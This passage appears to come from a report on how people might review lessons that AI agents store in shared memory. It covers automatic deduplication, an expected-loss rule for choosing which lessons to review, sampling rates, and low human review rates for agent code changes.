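An automatic review could tidy the lessons before people read them. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that assigns each lesson to one user or all users, and to one agent or all agents. The model that writes a lesson is given only one trajectory, so a later review of the whole store reconsiders who each lesson is for and merges duplicates. In two versions of the system, this review raised task success by 1.7 and 0.8 points, which is within the variation between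 runs. It also reduced how often one user's preferences turned up in another user's memory, from 4.8% to 3.6% of checks in one version and from 1.3% to 0.9% in the other. These gains are too small for automatic review to replace human review, but merging duplicates would save reviewers from reading the same lesson twice.

The firm should also consider how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a program has 90% confidence in its decision about a refund lesson, and a mistake would cost $1,000 before somebody noticed. It has only 50% confidence in its decision about a lesson on formatting summaries, but a mistake there would cost $20. The expected losses are $100 and $10. If a half-hour review costs $25 and corrects 80% of mistakes, the refund lesson is worth reviewing and the other isn't, even though the program has much less confidence in its formatting decision.

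This calculation depends on the program's confidence being accurate. In Qi and colleagues' study, people rejected all 11 memories that had passed the extra verification check, so lessons that look well supported also need some checking. If at least 5% of automatically shared lessons were bad, a random sample of 59 would very probably include a bad one. At half an hour each, reviewing that many every week would take about 30 hours, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the bad ones.

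People may also approve lessons without examining them closely. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) studied 6,819 code changes that coding agents proposed and software projects accepted. Only 1,501 (22%) had any review comments. Some developers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the figure gives little reason to assume that people will review thousands of short lessons more thoroughly.

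Reviewers could save more time by setting rules for whole kinds of lessons. For example, they could keep all returns policies local by default and share search-tool limits among shops that run the same software. Each rule might cover hundreds of lessons, though reviewers would still have to look for exceptions, such as a search tool that one shop has customised.
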